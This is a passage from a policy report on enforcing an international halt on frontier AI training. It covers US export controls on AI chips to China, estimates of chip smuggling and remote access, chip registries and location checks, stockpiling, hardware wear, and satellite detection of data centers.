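On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issued the first rule, which restricted exports to China of chips above a set performance level. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 modified to stay within the limits. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimate that these chips were only 10% to 30% behind the originals. The Chinese company DeepSeek used H800s to develop the models that made it famous.

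The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) amended the first rule a year later and ended those sales. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) describes a new limit on performance density, meant to stop buyers from replacing a few large chips with many small ones. The amended rule also covered companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. It extended licensing requirements to more than 40 countries because BIS had seen Chinese buyers obtain restricted items through third countries, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023).

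Nvidia designed another chip for the new limits, the H20, and China imported almost $18 billion worth. The United States began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025 and lifted the restrictions in July. China then restricted the imports itself. In January 2025, the Biden administration had issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system with a cap on chips for many countries (Mondaq, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*, 2025). The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

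In December 2025, President Trump approved sales to China of the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. BIS now reviews applications for the H200 and similar or weaker chips case by case, instead of presuming refusal. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the number shipped to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before export, and the buyer must screen anyone who will use them remotely. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are still too powerful to qualify.

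H200s sold under these licences and the H20s that China bought before April 2025 are legal, so they don't count as leakage. Anyone enforcing a halt would still have to find them, because legal chips can train a forbidden model as well as smuggled chips can.

### Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling

The most detailed estimate comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing. Its median estimate is that 660,000 H100e were smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's AI compute at that time and roughly a third of China's. The estimate counts only hardware that physically entered China, so it excludes rented compute.

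Epoch AI reached the estimate in two ways, one based on chips leaving legitimate supply chains and the other on chips sold to buyers in China. A smuggled chip has to go through both steps, so the two results should roughly agree.

The first calculation starts from allegations of chip diversion that Epoch AI collected from indictments and investigative journalism in 2024 and 2025. They cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for almost 90% of the H100e total. In one, the Justice Department accuses employees of the American server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, or about 141,000 H100e. In the other, about 111,000 H100e seem to be missing from the data centers of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Both cases were still allegations when Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026.

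Epoch AI then allowed for allegations that might be false or exaggerated. It assumed that between half and all of the Supermicro hardware reached China, although the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of it there. For Megaspeed, it assumed that between none and all of the missing chips did. It then scaled up the total to include undiscovered smuggling. Its central guess is that investigators and reporters have detected 25% of diverted compute, with a range from 10% to 80% (a note in the same report gives 10% to 60%). This guess draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and it is the largest source of uncertainty. The calculation gives a median of 530,000 H100e.

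The second calculation starts from the market inside China, where selling export-controlled chips is legal and dealers can advertise. Newspapers found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024. Epoch AI multiplied a range for the number of sellers by a range for each seller's annual sales, which ran from about 200 to 12,000 chips, with a higher upper limit for the months of the H20 ban. It then added about a fifth for companies that import chips without a dealer. The median estimate was 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

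Epoch AI simulated both calculations many times and averaged the results, giving more weight to the diversion side. The resulting range, 290,000 to 1.6 million, is narrower than either of the original ranges. It is probably too narrow, because both calculations use some of the same cases and newspaper reports, so their errors are not independent. Epoch AI also calls it almost certain that the total exceeds 300,000, although its model leaves roughly a 5% chance that the total is below 290,000.

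The yearly figures matter more for a halt than the total. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved chips equivalent to 159,000 H100s in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025. Computing power grew faster than the number of chips, which rose from 169,000 to 280,000, because more of the 2025 chips were powerful Blackwells. Smugglers who move the same number of chips each year therefore deliver more computing power each time Nvidia releases a better chip.

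### Why other counts are so different

In a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Grunewald and Fist estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, though they thought anything from 10,000 to several hundred thousand was possible. Besides press reports, they found 132 listings for controlled hardware on three Chinese websites, though some may be fake.

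C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, published much smaller numbers in September. It traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million. At the same average price, about $30,000 per chip, the 50 shipments would contain only around 440 chips.

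| Source | What it counts | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4ADS | Shipments that trade records identify | 2023–2025 | $13.4 million, or about 440 chips |
| Grunewald and Fist | All smuggling, including undetected | 2024 | 140,000 chips |
| Epoch AI, known cases | Allegations in indictments and the press | 2024–2025 | 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e |
| Epoch AI, full model | All smuggling, including undetected | Through 2025 | 466,000 chips, or 660,000 H100e |

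C4ADS counted only chips that a document explicitly names, and smugglers have a strong incentive to keep those names out of documents. C4ADS describes its findings as an understatement. The findings prove that the smuggling routes exist but give almost no indication of how many chips move along them.

The two models' estimates are closer than they look: for 2024 alone, Epoch AI estimates 169,000 chips and CNAS estimates 140,000. Most of the remaining gap comes from adding 2025 and converting chips to H100e. But the agreement is weak confirmation, because Epoch AI took its method for the resale market from Grunewald and Fist, including their assumptions about the number of sellers, and nobody outside the smuggling trade has a direct count.

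### What the cases show about the checks

Operation Gatekeeper is the clearest case, because part of it ended in guilty pleas. According to the Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Because that total includes attempted exports, Epoch AI counts only 1,776 chips from the plea as having reached China. The Dallas Express' *Houston Man Pleads Guilty in $160M Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Ring* reports that more than $50 million was wired from China and that the authorities seized over $50 million in hardware and cash.

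Prosecutors charged two other businessmen with conspiracy. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) reports those charges, which are not findings of guilt, separately from Hsu's plea.

Hsu's scheme ran for about seven months even though the company was in the United States, where American police could easily reach it. BIS depends on exporters to screen their customers. But Grunewald and Fist point out that exporters face criminal penalties only for wilful violations, so a seller is legally safer if it knows little about where its chips end up.

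Megaspeed is a much larger case, but the diversion there is still only alleged. Shilov reports in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* that the company grew out of a Chinese gaming business in 2023 and became one of Southeast Asia's biggest buyers of Nvidia hardware. A press investigation quoted by Epoch AI found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, while Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites listed about 86,000. The remaining 50,000 or so might be in China, but they might also be in storage, in transit or at a site the inventory missed.

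An American official visited a Megaspeed data center in Malaysia in September 2024 and saw Nvidia equipment still in its boxes, according to Tayyar's *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic account of a New York Times investigation. Officials worried that the boxes would be moved elsewhere after the visit, but they had no conclusive proof. Nvidia said its staff had visited the sites and found no sign of diversion (Znews' *Người phụ nữ bí ẩn đang gây rắc rối cho Nvidia*).

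Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in June 2025, but the New York Times reported that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments for another eight months (relayed in Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*). Nvidia says the Commerce Department allowed the shipments. By mid-November 2026, the US government had confirmed a criminal investigation but announced no charges (Khaleej Times' *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports following Nvidia scandal* (2026)). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned a few days earlier after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

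Whatever the investigators conclude, the checks could not establish where the chips were. Inspecting a chip once doesn't show where it will be a month later. Grunewald and Fist describe an earlier order of about 2,400 H100s that left for China some weeks after arriving at a Malaysian data center, and Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's staff had inspected what appears to be the same order on site. Repeated checks of individual chips against a chip registry would have exposed a gap of 50,000 much sooner.

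Follow-up was slow too. More than two years passed between the start of the Megaspeed investigation and its public confirmation, and Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that the Commerce Department had still not put the company on its trade blacklist. Prosecutors have had some success, charging 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. But enforcing a halt would require stopping a shipment within weeks, and these prosecutions took much longer.

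### Renting chips that never enter China

A Chinese company can train a model on chips it does not own. It can rent capacity in a data center in Malaysia, for example, send its data and code over the internet, and download the finished model. This is called remote access. Singh cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

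Until recently most companies assumed that this was legal. BIS had advised that selling computing capacity did not count as an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Orders for advanced chips from Southeast Asia then grew far beyond what the region's own AI companies seemed likely to need.

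BIS changed course on 16 November 2026 with a rule that took effect three days later. Anyone sending advanced chips to a data center outside the United States now needs a licence if they know that the site provides more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or 21 other countries under US arms embargoes. TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 of them would exceed the limit, as would 334 of the newer B200s.

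In the 16-bit arithmetic used for H100e, 12 million TPP is 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. At 40% utilisation that gives

7.5 × 10^17 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 10^25 FLOP per year.

A customer renting just under the limit would need about 50 years to match the largest publicly estimated training run of September 2025, so the limit is strict by the standards of frontier training. But it is about 47 times the 16-chip limit that Scher and colleagues propose for a halt, and such a customer could break their ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP in under six weeks.

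Operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting work between linked buildings. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule adds together sites whose networks let them operate as a single pool, even if the connection is only digital. Sellers must also collect evidence of how a data center screens its customers. If the data center refuses to provide it, BIS will presume that the seller knew of a forbidden use. The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that operators who already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

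The rule also now requires a licence to export physical chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there. Companies with an American headquarters or parent company are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

The other part of the November rule covers chip factories and packaging plants. A Chinese company could once design a chip and have a foreign factory make it, sometimes without the factory knowing who the real customer was. Grunewald and Fist cite estimates that TSMC made two to three million processor dies for Huawei, enough for 750,000 to 1.1 million finished AI chips. By number of chips, this would exceed Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of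 Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) had already given factories and packagers procedures for checking what they were making and for whom. The November rule removes some of the ways to clear a suspicious chip, and requires a licence for certain advanced chips if their designer lacks approved or authorised status. This may be the easiest part of the rule to enforce because there are so few advanced factories and packaging plants.

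The rule still has several gaps. It does not cover data centers inside the United States, because a chip that stays in the country is not an export. It measures capacity at each site or linked group, so it seems to allow a customer to rent smaller amounts from several unconnected operators. It exempts systems used only to recommend products or content, so someone has to verify that the chips do nothing else. BIS can also approve licences above the limit.

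The rule may not survive in its present form either. BIS now claims that its 2023 rule already banned renting to Chinese companies when they used more than half of a data center's capacity, but Morrison Foerster calls such claims contestable. WilmerHale notes that BIS had earlier asked Congress for a law on remote access, apparently believing it needed one. The House has passed such a bill, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), but it is not yet law. The rule is weeks old, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works.

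Rented compute is a much smaller problem for a halt than smuggled compute, because rented chips stay in the host country, where inspectors can visit them and the operator can cut off a customer within minutes. A coalition that included the main hosting countries could end most remote access almost at once, but it could not shut off smuggled chips in unknown buildings in a city such as Shenzhen.

### How much training the smuggled chips could do

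Epoch AI's median of 660,000 H100e represents a large amount of training. At 40% utilisation:

660,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 8.3 × 10^27 FLOP per year.

Running together, the chips could match the largest publicly estimated run of September 2025 in about three weeks. They would need a little over four months to reach 3 × 10^27 FLOP, a rough extrapolation for a frontier run in December 2026. Reaching that level would take ten months with the low estimate of 290,000 chips and about eight weeks with the high estimate of 1.6 million.

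These chips belong to many companies, which bought them in batches of a few hundred or a few thousand and use some of them to run models. A government could requisition them, but bringing them together would take time and a great deal of electricity, and would be hard to hide. However, a secret project could exceed the strictest proposed threshold within days using 10,000 H100e, which is 1.5% of the median estimate.

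### Would a halt leak this badly?

If a halt leaked as much as American export controls did in 2025, it would fail quickly. The table assumes that a violator starts with no chips, receives them at a steady rate through the year and uses all of them for one training run.

| Leakage (H100e per year) | Time to 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Time to 3 × 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 480,000 (Epoch AI's estimate for 2025) | 5 months | 1 year |
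| 48,000 | 15 months | 3 years |
| 4,800 | 4 years | 10 years |

Cutting leakage to a hundredth makes the halt last only ten times as long, because the early chips keep working as later ones arrive. Better algorithms and any chips the violator already had would shorten all these times. For the halt to last a decade, enforcers would have to do far better than the United States has done since 2022.

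Enforcement could probably be much more effective. The American effort has been small, with BIS having $55 million for export enforcement in 2024 and one officer to cover all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers could spend more than fifteen times as much on evading the AI chip controls as BIS could spend on enforcing them. The largest alleged diversions also passed through big companies, whose invoices and shipping records auditors could check. However, Supermicro and Megaspeed are only the cases that were discovered, and undetected smuggling may look different.

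Smugglers also benefited from a boom in chip sales. Even 660,000 H100e was only about 3% of the world's AI compute, small enough to go unnoticed amid the legal trade. If a halt stopped the production of training chips, or required each one to be registered at the factory, there would be far fewer to divert and each loss would be easier to notice.

Scarcity would raise the price, though, and a government that wanted a forbidden model might pay almost anything. Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips in 2024 cost little more than legal ones and arrived within weeks. Epoch AI puts resale prices at up to twice the manufacturer's price. These low markups suggest that enforcement has caused smugglers little trouble and could be made much tougher. But because markups have been low, nobody knows how much smuggling would continue if the price rose tenfold.

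Whether China joins a halt matters more than the enforcement budget. BIS can investigate little inside the country, and Chinese dealers break no Chinese law. If China joined and meant to comply, its police could close the open market, and private buyers would lose the easiest way to get controlled chips. This would not stop the Chinese government from cheating, since it could protect its own suppliers while arresting everyone else's. If China stayed out, conditions would be much as they are now, except that the coalition could spend more and control production.

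A halt would also need steadier rules. The United States tightened its controls in 2022 and 2023, banned and then allowed the H20, wrote a worldwide licensing system that it never enforced, and approved the H200 after prosecuting people for smuggling it. Each change gave buyers time to stock up or find another way to get chips. An international agreement would be harder for one government to revise, but any gaps would take longer to fix.

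Even perfect enforcement from now on would not remove the chips already in China. According to Epoch AI's figures, China had more than a million H100e at the end of 2025 from legal imports and its own factories, in addition to smuggled chips. A Chinese holdout could train on all of these chips without receiving another, and supply controls would constrain it only as the chips wore out or became too few to keep up.

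## Counts of existing chips: stockpiling before a halt and wear during it

Stopping every chip factory on the day a halt began would not reduce the training power of chips already sold, and a government could have hidden some of them by then. How long the halt lasts therefore depends partly on how well enforcers can count existing chips, how many chips countries buy during negotiations, and how quickly chips fail once the halt begins.

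### How many chips there are

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Of these, 15.7 million belong to identified companies. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million have Chinese owners and 3.36 million belong to small known companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

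These numbers are almost certainly in H100e, not physical chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives the total sold by the end of 2025 as about 20 million H100e. The Chinese share, 5.5% of the 20.2 million, also fits Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales, Nvidia itself counted 4 million physical chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwells through October 2025.

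For a given H100e total, the number of missing chips to search for depends on the model. A million H100e could be about 440,000 of Nvidia's B200s or more than 3 million of its older A100s.

The missing million is also a judgement rather than a count, because Epoch AI does not track individual chips. According to its *Methodology* for chip ownership, Epoch AI estimates sales from Nvidia's revenue and average prices, then divides them among customers using analysts' estimates and company accounts. For example, it assigns Microsoft 21% of Nvidia's data-center revenue and gives Amazon and Google equal shares because the evidence does not show which share is larger. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its sales estimates a 90% range of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction. An error of only 10% in the total would be 2 million H100e, twice the missing amount.

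Smuggled chips make the count even less certain. Epoch AI includes them in total sales but not in China's share, so they appear under whichever company seemed to buy them. Its median estimate is that 660,000 H100 equivalents were smuggled, which could account for two-thirds of the missing million. The data also leave out unsold inventory, smaller chip designers and chips Nvidia sold before 2022.

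These figures are for the end of 2025, and the stock has grown a great deal since. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The figures in Voronoi's *Ranked* add up to about 4.5 million H100e shipped by the five largest designers in the last quarter of 2025, while Epoch AI's rounded totals imply about 4 million. If sales keep growing at the same rate, the stock will reach about 50 million H100e by the end of 2026.

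Google's chips offer a rough check on that extrapolation. They made up 22% of the late 2025 shipments, and Broadcom, which supplies them to Google, shipped 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026. If Google's share stayed the same, the world total for that quarter was about 9 million H100e, which matches the extrapolation.

### Knowing who owns a chip does not show where it is

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns chips but not where they are. It lists rented chips under the cloud company that owns them, so the data do not show who is using them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025 but owned very little of the hardware. By the same estimates, the five leading American developers together used about 6.1 million H100e, less than a third of all the chips sold, so inspectors who visited only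 those developers would miss most of the stock.

The stock is concentrated enough to make a full count conceivable. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of it. Customs records suggest that 72% of the compute sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China made itself. If those shares still hold, the two countries could declare about 41 million H100e between them, leaving about 9 million elsewhere.

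China's total is much less certain than America's. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to 2.8 million H100e, including chips it rents abroad, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. If China declared 2 million, outsiders could not tell from this estimate whether it was telling the truth.

Public records show the location of only part of the stock. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had found the sites of about 15% of it. Epoch AI now covers 96 data centers with room for a combined 15.1 gigawatts of computing equipment. Four of the largest average about 1,080 H100e per megawatt. If the others matched them, the 96 sites would hold 16 million H100e, or about a third of the present stock. The true share is probably lower, because older sites have less efficient chips.

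Some chips are not in a data center. Epoch AI estimates that if installation takes three months, about 4 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were not yet running. With a six-month delay, the number would be 8 million. Today a three-month delay would leave roughly 10 million H100e in warehouses, in transit or with the companies that build them into servers.

This would be a good time to steal chips, because no customer would lose a working service. Chip designers often record a sale when they deliver to a server maker, so their books may not show the final buyer. The alleged diversion of chips at Supermicro, a server maker, is an example.

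### How a registry would find the missing chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips instead of relying on a search for secret data centers. Hidden sites may be hard to find, and many small sites may soon be able to train a model together, but all the chips come from a narrow supply chain. Enforcers would locate each chip at one point in time and then keep it under watch.

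Counting the chips already sold would require an audit. Chip designers would give inspectors the serial number and first buyer of every chip. Each buyer would then have to produce the chip, name the next buyer or prove that the chip was destroyed. Inspectors would visit the declared sites and match the hardware against the list. They would then have the serial number and last known holder of each missing chip, which is far more useful than an estimate that a million chips are missing.

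A government could corrupt this audit by having its own chip companies leave chips off the list. Auditors could catch this by comparing the list with memory makers' records of high-bandwidth memory deliveries. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) notes that an H100 carries five stacks of this memory and an H200 carries six. Suppose memory makers had delivered 6 million stacks for H200s, but the list contained only 950,000 of the chips. That would leave 300,000 stacks unexplained, enough for another 50,000 H200s. This check would work less well for Huawei, because outsiders do not know who makes the memory for its best chips.

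Monitoring after the audit could be simple, with inspectors recounting the chips at intervals and installing cameras to make sure none left the building. Scher and Thiergart think this could start immediately, but governments would have to let foreign inspectors into their data centers.

The less intrusive alternative is to check chips' locations over the internet. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the response. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. A server in Malaysia could confirm that a chip had not gone to Shenzhen, but could not identify the building it was in.

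The weak point of location checks is that someone could extract a chip's key and have another computer answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart therefore expect the checks to need better security against tampering, either in new chips or in a second processor that owners attach to existing ones.

In May 2025, US Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which proposed such checks for export controls. As introduced, it called for location verification on controlled chips within 180 days of enactment and required exporters to report any chips they learned had been diverted. The verification requirement applied to chips before export, so it would have done little about chips already abroad, and a halt would also need the audit to cover those.

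The registry has to include old chips too. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds that a developer trying to stay below a 16-H100e reporting limit would often do best with the A100, which Nvidia released in 2020. It is cheap and plentiful, and has a lot of memory for its computing power. Fifty A100s fit under the limit. Rahman recommends that registration rules cover a cluster's memory as well as its speed, and that investigators use forensic accounting to find undeclared purchases.

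### What a government could stockpile

Finished chips are the most useful thing to buy before a halt, because they need only servers, networking and electricity to run. A secret project inside a country that has joined the halt would mainly want finished chips. It could also stockpile processor dies and memory, but it would then need a hidden packaging plant to join them.

A holdout can assemble chips openly, so every stage of production is worth stockpiling:

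- Processor dies save the holdout from having to make the most difficult part. The dies that TSMC made for Huawei show that such a stock can run into the millions.
- HBM is the part that China is shortest of. Without it, a stock of dies is useless. With 600,000 suitable stacks, a chipmaker could complete 100,000 processors that use as many as the H200.
- Lithography machines keep producing for years, and the stock of chips grows all that time.
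- Spare parts keep both the factories and the data centers running after foreign suppliers leave.

Chinese companies have already stockpiled equipment in response to export controls, for instance by buying DUV machines years before they needed them. They had time to buy because the controls arrived in stages. Companies would probably have even more warning of a halt, since governments would have to negotiate it.

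### What a month of warning adds

If sales have kept growing at Epoch AI's rate, chipmakers are now delivering about 3.5 million H100e a month. China's share would be about 350,000 a month if it is 10% of the total. The MATCH Act would allow at most eight months for persuading allies, and in that time chipmakers would add about 28 million H100e to the world's stock even if sales stopped growing.

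Most of those chips would go to the same large companies that buy them now, and could be found through a registry. The danger is in the few that a government might buy through front companies, which would not require a surge in production. Producers could hardly provide a surge at short notice anyway, because memory and packaging are already scarce, so a rush before a halt would mostly change who gets the chips and how much they pay.

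The next table shows what would happen if violators hid 1% of the world's chips. The rows for 2026 and 2027 are extrapolations. The times assume 40% utilisation and one training run on all the hidden chips.

| End of year | World stock (H100e) | Monthly sales (H100e) | 1% of stock (H100e) | Time to 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Time to 3 × 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 million | 1.5 million | 200,000 | 2.4 months | 14 months |
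| 2026 | 50 million | 3.5 million | 500,000 | 1 month | 6 months |
| 2027 | 130 million | 9 million | 1.3 million | 11 days | 2 months |

An audit that found 99% of the world's chips would still miss enough for a frontier-sized run within months. To be sure that no more than 10,000 H100e were hidden, enforcers would have to account for 99.98% of today's stock, or 99.99% after another year of growth.

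The scenario in the last row may never happen. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026 but sees no guarantee that rapid growth will continue after that. Even if growth slows, a later halt would be harder to start than an earlier one. Negotiators could reduce this problem by agreeing on chip registration before the rest of the treaty, so that every chip sold during the remaining talks is registered.

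### Interruptions are not dead chips

Chips wear out, and hidden ones would be hard to replace during a halt. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) gives some evidence of how often they fail. It reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. The chips ran for a combined 21 million hours, so there was about one interruption per 50,000 chip-hours, or about one every six years for a single chip running continuously.

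Faulty processors caused 148 of the interruptions, and faults in their HBM caused another 72. Software bugs caused 54, and most of the rest came from network equipment, maintenance and other server parts.

An interruption mainly reflects how much the chips in a training run depend on each other. They constantly exchange results, so a fault in one can stop all 16,384. Engineers then isolate the affected server and restart the run from its last saved copy. A reset or a new cable may be enough to get the server working again, and even a processor that Meta listed as faulty may have been repairable.

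The record still gives an upper limit on permanent losses. If all 220 processor and memory faults had destroyed a chip, the cluster would have lost about 9% of its chips a year. If every interruption had destroyed one, the loss would have been about 16%. Real losses were presumably well below both. New hardware often has a burst of early failures, which would make these figures too high for later years, but old hardware can start to fail faster.

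The first H100s are only about four years old, so nobody has observed how they wear over ten years. Epoch AI says that AI hardware generally lasts several years but that the exact lifetime is controversial. It assumes that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are still in use. IFP found that developers have used each generation of chips for frontier training for about four years on average, but this reflects competition more than wear. Developers switch because newer chips are faster and cheaper to run, and that reason would disappear in a halt with no newer chips to buy.

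### How a hidden stock shrinks

The table below covers 100,000 hidden H100s that run continuously. The 3% loss rate is an assumption for a well-maintained site, and the other two rates are the ceilings from Meta's data. The last two columns give the number of spare chips the violator would have to store at the start to keep all 100,000 running, assuming stored chips do not fail.

| Permanent loss per year | Left after 5 years, no spares | Left after 10 years, no spares | Spares needed for 5 years | Spares needed for 10 years |
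|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 86,000 | 74,000 | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| 9% | 62,000 | 39,000 | 45,000 | 90,000 |
| 16% | 42,000 | 17,000 | 80,000 | 160,000 |

Spare parts matter as well as spare chips. An H100 server usually holds eight chips, so a failed power supply or circuit board can leave eight working chips idle. A violator with no spare parts could strip some servers to repair others, but it would lose computing power faster than it would from chip failures alone.

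For a large stock, wear makes little difference to a single forbidden run. 100,000 H100e would take 2.4 years to reach 3 × 10^27 FLOP without failures, and 2.7 years with a 9% annual loss and no spares. If algorithmic progress continued at threefold a year, about a month of it would offset a year of wear at 9%.

Small stocks are different, because their chips may die before they finish. At a 9% annual loss, 10,000 H100e would need five years instead of four to reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP. They could never reach 3 × 10^27. Their total output over their whole lifetime is roughly their first year's output divided by the loss rate:

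1.26 × 10^26 / 0.09 ≈ 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP.

At a 3% loss rate, the limit would be about 4 × 10^27, but the chips would take about forty years to reach 3 × 10^27. A violator with a small stock could also switch its chips off while waiting for better methods, which should slow the wear considerably.

A Chinese holdout could also still do large training runs after a decade of wear. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.8 million H100e at the end of 2025, counting smuggled chips. If 9% of them failed each year and China neither made nor obtained any more, it would have about 700,000 left after ten years. Those could complete a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP in about four months.

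Owners of declared sites could hide working chips by reporting them as failed. If 3% of a declared stock of 50 million H100e failed each year, owners would report 1.5 million H100e as failed. If 1% of those reports were false, 15,000 working H100e could leave the registry each year, enough to more than double a hidden stock of 10,000 within a year. Inspectors would have to collect each failed chip, check its serial number and destroy it before removing it from the registry.

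## Satellite surveys and inspections: what size of data center can be found

Chips that an audit has missed still need a building with a large power supply and a way to get rid of the heat, so enforcers can search for the building too. Published methods can find a site of roughly 10,000 H100e or more if its owner is not hiding it. The evidence for that limit is thin, and a determined government might be able to hide a larger one.

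### What satellite images show

Epoch AI distinguishes AI data centers from warehouses and factories by a combination of three features. The first is cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, which usually looks like rows of boxes with fans on top. The second is a line of backup generators, mostly diesel, beside the building. The third is a substation, which connects the site to the grid. American substations usually stand in the open, but in China a building often covers them, leaving only the cables visible.

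The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images with ten-metre pixels, which are sharp enough to show that someone has cleared a field. Analysts need commercial images with pixels of about 30 centimetres to count the fans on a cooling unit.

Construction is the easiest stage to follow. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, compares images of a 100-megawatt (MW) site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with the developer's announcements. In April 2025 the developer said the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations. The steel was only nearing completion in August.

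A finished site changes less, but analysts can still tell whether it is running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a campus of Huawei data centers in Inner Mongolia by satellite, which doesn't require Huawei's permission. Epoch AI concluded that the first building was operating in June 2025 because coloured smears appeared over some of its cooling fans in images. Turning blades leave these smears because the satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment. In March 2026, water vapour above the cooling towers suggested that the building was still in use.

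Huawei started clearing the land in October 2023, 20 months before the first building was running. A country that had to build a large new site for a forbidden project would therefore give other countries well over a year's warning. It would give much less warning if it put the chips in an existing building.

Thermal images can add evidence that a site is active. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes an image with 3.5-metre pixels in which the cooling systems and transformers stand out. But that site was a bitcoin mine, and heat alone is not enough to tell what the chips are computing. FAS still lists thermal imaging of AI data centers as a topic for future research.

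Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, and from the side as well as from above. xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data center in Memphis, but aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and 12 were visible in an October satellite image. Imagery led to compliance in this case, but the site's location was already public knowledge and local authorities had power over it.

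### From cooling fans to computing power

Epoch AI estimates a site's size from its cooling equipment. Analysts identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and measure their fans. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products, then gives the amount of heat each unit can remove. The next step is a short calculation:

computing equipment's power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

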